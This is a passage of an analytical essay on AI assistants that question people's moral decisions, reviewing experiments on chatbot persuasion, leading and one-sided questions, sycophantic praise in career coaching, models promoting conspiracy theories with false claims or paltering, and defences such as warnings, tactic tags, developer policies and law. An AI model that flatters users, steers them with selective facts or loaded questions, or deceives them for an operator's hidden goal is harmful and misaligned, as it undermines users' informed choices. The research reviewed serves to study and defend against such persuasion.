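In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) describes an assistant called SocrAI that would question people about their moral decisions but never decide for them. It extends a design he developed with Jan Deckers. The user proposes an answer to her own problem, and SocrAI then asks about its weak points, such as a claim with no facts behind it or a conclusion that doesn't follow. If the daughter says that nursing homes are cruel, it might ask what she means by "cruel", how much she knows about the home nearby, and whether she would call a hospital cruel for the same reasons. It would also tell her what the main ethical theories imply about her case, and warn her if she was too tired to decide well.

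Lara prefers SocrAI's questioning to an artificial moral adviser that applies the user's own principles. Once users have told such an adviser what they value, they can do little except accept or reject its answers, and if it broke down they would decide no better than before. Someone who has practised answering SocrAI's questions should be able to reason better even without it.

Lara also argues that SocrAI could teach better than a human who used the same method. It could search far more information, work at any hour and in many languages, and avoid the moods and loyalties that bias a human teacher. To keep users from becoming attached to it, he would not give it a face or have it imitate feelings. He had no working assistant on which to test these claims, and in 2021 he conceded that human teachers were much better at conversation. Language models have since removed most of that disadvantage.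 Neutrality is harder to establish, because Lara assumes that a machine will be free of human bias as long as nobody manipulates it.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a chatbot with no assigned position leaves people's views unchanged. In its experiment, people in the UK talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, while a control group recorded their own views (616 people in all). One version of the chatbot had instructions to hold that feminism has not gone far enough, another that it has gone too far, and a third had no position. None had instructions to persuade. Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" on an 11-point scale with the first version, 0.38 points towards "too far" with the second, and 0.37 points towards "not far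 enough" with the third. The supposedly neutral chatbot therefore influenced people about as much as the one instructed to hold that feminism has gone too far.

The study covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and good arguments may be easier to find on one side of this question. The neutral chatbot also brought in new evidence in 73% of its conversations, so it wasn't Socratic. But the study shows that a designer can't make a chatbot neutral just by leaving a position out of its instructions.

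SocrAI would also have to challenge people, and telling a chatbot to do so may not be enough. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,930 turns between GPT-4o and 185 young adults who were thinking about their careers. In the larger of its two studies, the system prompt told the chatbot to ask gently challenging questions and not to validate everything automatically. The chatbot raised a doubt of its own in 1.2% of its turns, and more than half of the participants finished all four sessions without hearing one. It praised or reassured participants in 52% of turns. It did much better on rules that anyone can check, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, which it kept 72% of the time.

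Users can hardly notice when an AI fails to challenge them. Designers could replace vague instructions with a rule that an auditor can check by counting, such as requiring the AI to raise at least one objection in every session to whichever option the user favours. Newer models may follow vague instructions better than GPT-4o did, but designers have to count the objections to find out.

The career conversations came from a randomised trial in which other participants answered nearly the same questions on a plain form. In the larger study, the people who talked to the chatbot ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. This doesn't support Lara's claim about teaching, although the study compared the chatbot with a form, not a human teacher. Doubt also isn't always bad, since someone who is less settled may be more willing to listen.

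Research on learning is mixed too. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites work in which explanations phrased as questions helped people spot flaws in reasoning, and other work in which questions alone increased people's engagement but not their learning.

### Questions that contain the answer

The chatbot that Teng and colleagues used to change people's moral ratings worked mostly by asking questions, so a rule against making recommendations would not have stopped it. The simplest way to do this is to ask a question that takes something for granted, such as "When will you tell your father about the move?", which assumes there will be a move.

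A method that looks fairer is to ask good questions about only one option. Suppose each probing question has a 20% chance of revealing a serious problem. If a chatbot asks the daughter ten such questions about home care and none about the nursing home, she has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one serious problem with home care, and she will find none with the nursing home. She will also have found any problems herself. Lara expects people to feel more motivated by conclusions they have worked for. If he is right, one-sided questions could fix a view more firmly than a lecture would.

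Leading questions can change what people think they saw. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes an experiment in which a chatbot asked witnesses misleading questions and increased their false memories. The chatbot confirmed their mistakes and elaborated on them. When people weren't sure whether a robber had a tattoo, it kept suggesting that he did.

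A chatbot can also pressure people by repeating a question. In one exchange that Nepal and colleagues paraphrase, a participant asked to choose between seeking advice and applying widely for jobs preferred to do both. The chatbot agreed that this made sense, then asked which one felt right. The participants it pressed most often to decide ended with the most doubt about their careers. The researchers didn't randomly assign how often the chatbot pressed each person, so doubtful people may have been pressed more because they hesitated more. Still, the form asked for each decision only once, and a chatbot that asks questions could also accept "I haven't decided" as an answer.

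Transcripts can partly show whether an AI guide is open to challenge. Frantzi and colleagues found that their chatbot asked loaded questions more often when assigned to defend the view that feminism had gone too far than when assigned the opposite view. It also changed the subject in 55% of conversations, compared with 21% to 27% in the other two groups. It engaged with the reasons of 92% of the users who agreed with it but only about a quarter of those who disagreed. An auditor could test any AI guide by having testers argue each side and counting how often the guide answers their reasons.

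### Holding a chatbot to the facts

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The chatbots were allowed to lie in every experiment except the third.

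| Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change in belief when arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, chatbots that could lie were about as good at promoting the theories as at arguing against them. The truth did have one advantage in the first experiment, where 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

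Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it more than 60% less effective at promoting the theories, but about as effective as before at arguing against them. When the chatbot did promote a theory, it had fewer claims to use, and its effect was 64% of the standard model's. In about 15% of conversations, it didn't promote the theory at all and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. On these figures, a little under half of the total loss in effectiveness came from the chatbot not promoting the theory as instructed.

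GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved like this without the instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory and let it invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. So developers can build a model that is hard to use to promote falsehoods, though three of the four companies in the test had not done so.

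An accurate chatbot can still mislead. Even when the chatbot was instructed to be accurate, belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points, because it could select suggestive facts and omit their context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. A chatbot that gave the daughter only the facts against nursing homes would also be paltering, and a fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find no errors.

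Accuracy protects people even less on questions about values, which fact-checking can't settle. Accuracy helped in these experiments because nearly all the theories were false.

If a developer also required moral truth, somebody would have to decide what it is. *Truthful AI* (2021) raises this worry even about ordinary facts. Whoever controls the body that judges what is true could use it for propaganda or censorship, or an accepted view could become impossible to correct. The paper therefore favours rules against egregious untruths over rules that make AI systems conform.

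### Taking it back

After a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and had a second chatbot correct the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversations. In the second experiment, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below that level. On the outcome account of indoctrination, this is encouraging, because people were still open to correction.

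The correction may not have undone all the harm. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against their theory ended with their belief 12.1 points below where it started, and in the second, 12.9 points below. Those who were misled first and corrected afterwards ended only 3 to 6 points below, so they still believed the theory more than they would have after an honest conversation alone. The first chatbot may have had some lasting influence, or the correction may have been weaker because it dealt only with particular false claims.

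The test also made it easy for people to change their minds. They were corrected immediately, on a theory they had chosen because they were unsure of it, and they were told that the chatbot had deceived them. If the daughter has spent a year caring for her father because a chatbot convinced her that she owed it to him, she has much more to lose by changing her mind, and she may never be told that the chatbot had hidden instructions.

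People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post and said how likely they were to share it. Hearing the case against a theory cut the proportion of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that proportion by 9 points at most. This caution should slow the spread of false beliefs, but a person who keeps a new belief to herself is also less likely to hear an objection to it.

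### Warning the user

Telling people only that a message comes from an AI does little to limit its influence. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, such a label made no difference to how far people's views shifted, while a card showing the chatbot's instructions halved the shift. Operators with something to hide won't show their instructions, so a warning that doesn't depend on their honesty would be more useful.

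*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans that tested a general warning about AI persuasion. The warning, a short paragraph, explained that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, or one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. On average, the warning reduced the change in their views by 48%. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this had no detectable further effect.

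The 48% figure is less certain than it looks. People who saw no warning moved 8.42 points on average, and the average reduction was 2.06 points, only about a quarter of that. The two averaging methods weight topics differently. Both percentages may also be too low. Except for people near the middle of the scale, the chatbot argued against whatever view each person started with, so some of the 8.42 points is probably regression to the mean, which no warning could prevent. If regression accounted for 2 of those points, the warning would have removed about a third of the real persuasion instead of a quarter.

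The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general. But every participant talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, so this doesn't show that the warning made them more discerning. Warned people might discount honest advice too, as some did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

A warning also works only when there is something to resist. Warnings made no detectable difference to users of biased writing assistants or to the conspiracy believers in *Just the Facts*. Orchinik and Rand gave the warning just before a single conversation, but the daughter might stop reading it by the second week.

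### Pointing out the tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a defence that works during the conversation. Under any reply that uses a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, the DISARM interface puts a tag that identifies the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users can open the tag to see the wording in question, how it might influence them, and which hidden incentive it could serve. The designers had first built a panel that listed everything the chatbot had done so far, but most of the 12 people who tried it found it overwhelming and ignored it. The short tags worked better. One participant said they had felt the chatbot pushing but "didn't know how".

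The designers then had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who used DISARM moved 78% less towards the objective than those who didn't. They also thought the advice was more biased and the chatbot less ethical and reliable.

That is the largest reduction of any defence tested here, but every participant was talking to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment didn't test the effect of false alarms. These could be common. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were manipulative, a detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones would flag 90 manipulative conversations and 495 honest ones. Only about 15% of its warnings would be right, and users would learn either to ignore the warnings or to distrust good advice.

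The interface could also miss the most effective steering, since *The Hidden Puppet Master* found almost no relation between manipulative language and belief change. To flag a one-sided set of true facts, it would need the facts the chatbot had left out. And someone independent would have to run it, since a nursing-home chain has no reason to install it on its own chatbot.

### What developers promise

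OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, says that a model must not steer users to pursue its own agenda. It counts psychological manipulation, selective emphasis, and concealing relevant facts as steering. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution allows Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It also asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives and to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks to so many people. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong.

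As written, these rules cover the one-sided facts that an accuracy requirement misses. But they are also rules about manner, and GPT-4o mostly ignored rules of that kind in the career conversations. Training models on such rules, as developers do, may work better than only adding them to a prompt, but the results were uneven in the conspiracy experiments. GPT-5.2 rarely agreed to promote conspiracy theories, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o did so in 97% of conversations. So did Claude Opus 4.6, and 41% of the claims it made for the theories were false, although Anthropic's constitution doesn't let operators use Claude to deceive users against their interests.

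The test of whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing its influence also works only for influence that the model can recognise. If a model leans towards family duty because of its training text but doesn't recognise that it does, the test will miss this influence.

Developers also publish frameworks for severe risks, and these treat persuasion quite differently:

- OpenAI made persuasion one of the risks it tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023. It removed persuasion in April 2025 and left it to the Model Spec and its rules for users.
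- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, set thresholds for help with weapons and for automated AI research, but none for persuasion.
- Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold concerns models that somebody could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the result.

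Even Google DeepMind's threshold would not apply to a chatbot that shifted millions of people's views two points in favour of nursing homes, unless someone could show that severe harm followed.

### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
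- **Distortion.** The aim or the effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- **Decision.** She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- **Harm.** This causes significant harm to her, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a nursing-home chain's chatbot falsely tells the daughter that the last room will go on Friday, and she signs a contract she can't afford. That probably meets all four conditions. If the home is good and the price is fair, the chatbot has still deceived her in the same way, but it is hard to identify any harm.

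A change of values is harder still to fit under the ban. The ban requires a decision, so a chatbot that changed what the daughter thinks children owe their parents would not break it until she acted on the new view. Even then, somebody would have to show significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions damage to physical health, psychological health and financial interests, and it allows for harm that builds up over time, but it doesn't mention a change of values. A court could hardly call the new values harmful in themselves without deciding that the old ones were better.

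The ban might apply to a chatbot that slowly made someone anxious, isolated or poor by changing her values, because she would have suffered an ordinary harm. It is also unclear how "purposefully" applies to a technique that emerged in training without anyone choosing it. The law therefore covers the false deadline much better than the unintended lean. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it too requires significant harm.

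### Governments that choose the values

China regulates emotional influence more directly. Its 2026 rules on human-like AI services cover chatbots that imitate a personality and form emotional ties with users. The country's internet regulator published a draft in December 2025 that prohibited using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and designing services to replace human company or make people dependent. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Unlike the EU's ban, these rules would apply to a chatbot that sounded hurt whenever the daughter mentioned a nursing home, even if she never signed anything.

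The same draft asked developers to use training data that reflects "core socialist values", and China has required generative AI services to uphold those values since 2023. The rules therefore protect users from manipulation by companies, but they also limit which values a chatbot may question. A user can argue with the chatbot about her father, but its conclusions on some political questions are set in advance.

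In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order covers only what the government buys, but a developer may follow it in other products too, to avoid maintaining two versions of its model.

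Someone has to decide whether an answer is neutral in this sense. The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as the main objectionable ideology, and a different government could use the same wording but name another. Any answer about what children owe their parents gives some considerations priority, so an official who disliked those priorities could call the answer ideological.

The order's disclosure provision is less open to that abuse. A seller can meet part of the requirement by giving the agency documents such as the model's system prompt and specifications. Anyone who reads these documents can see which way they lean and look for the other side. But the public can read them only if the agency or the company publishes them.
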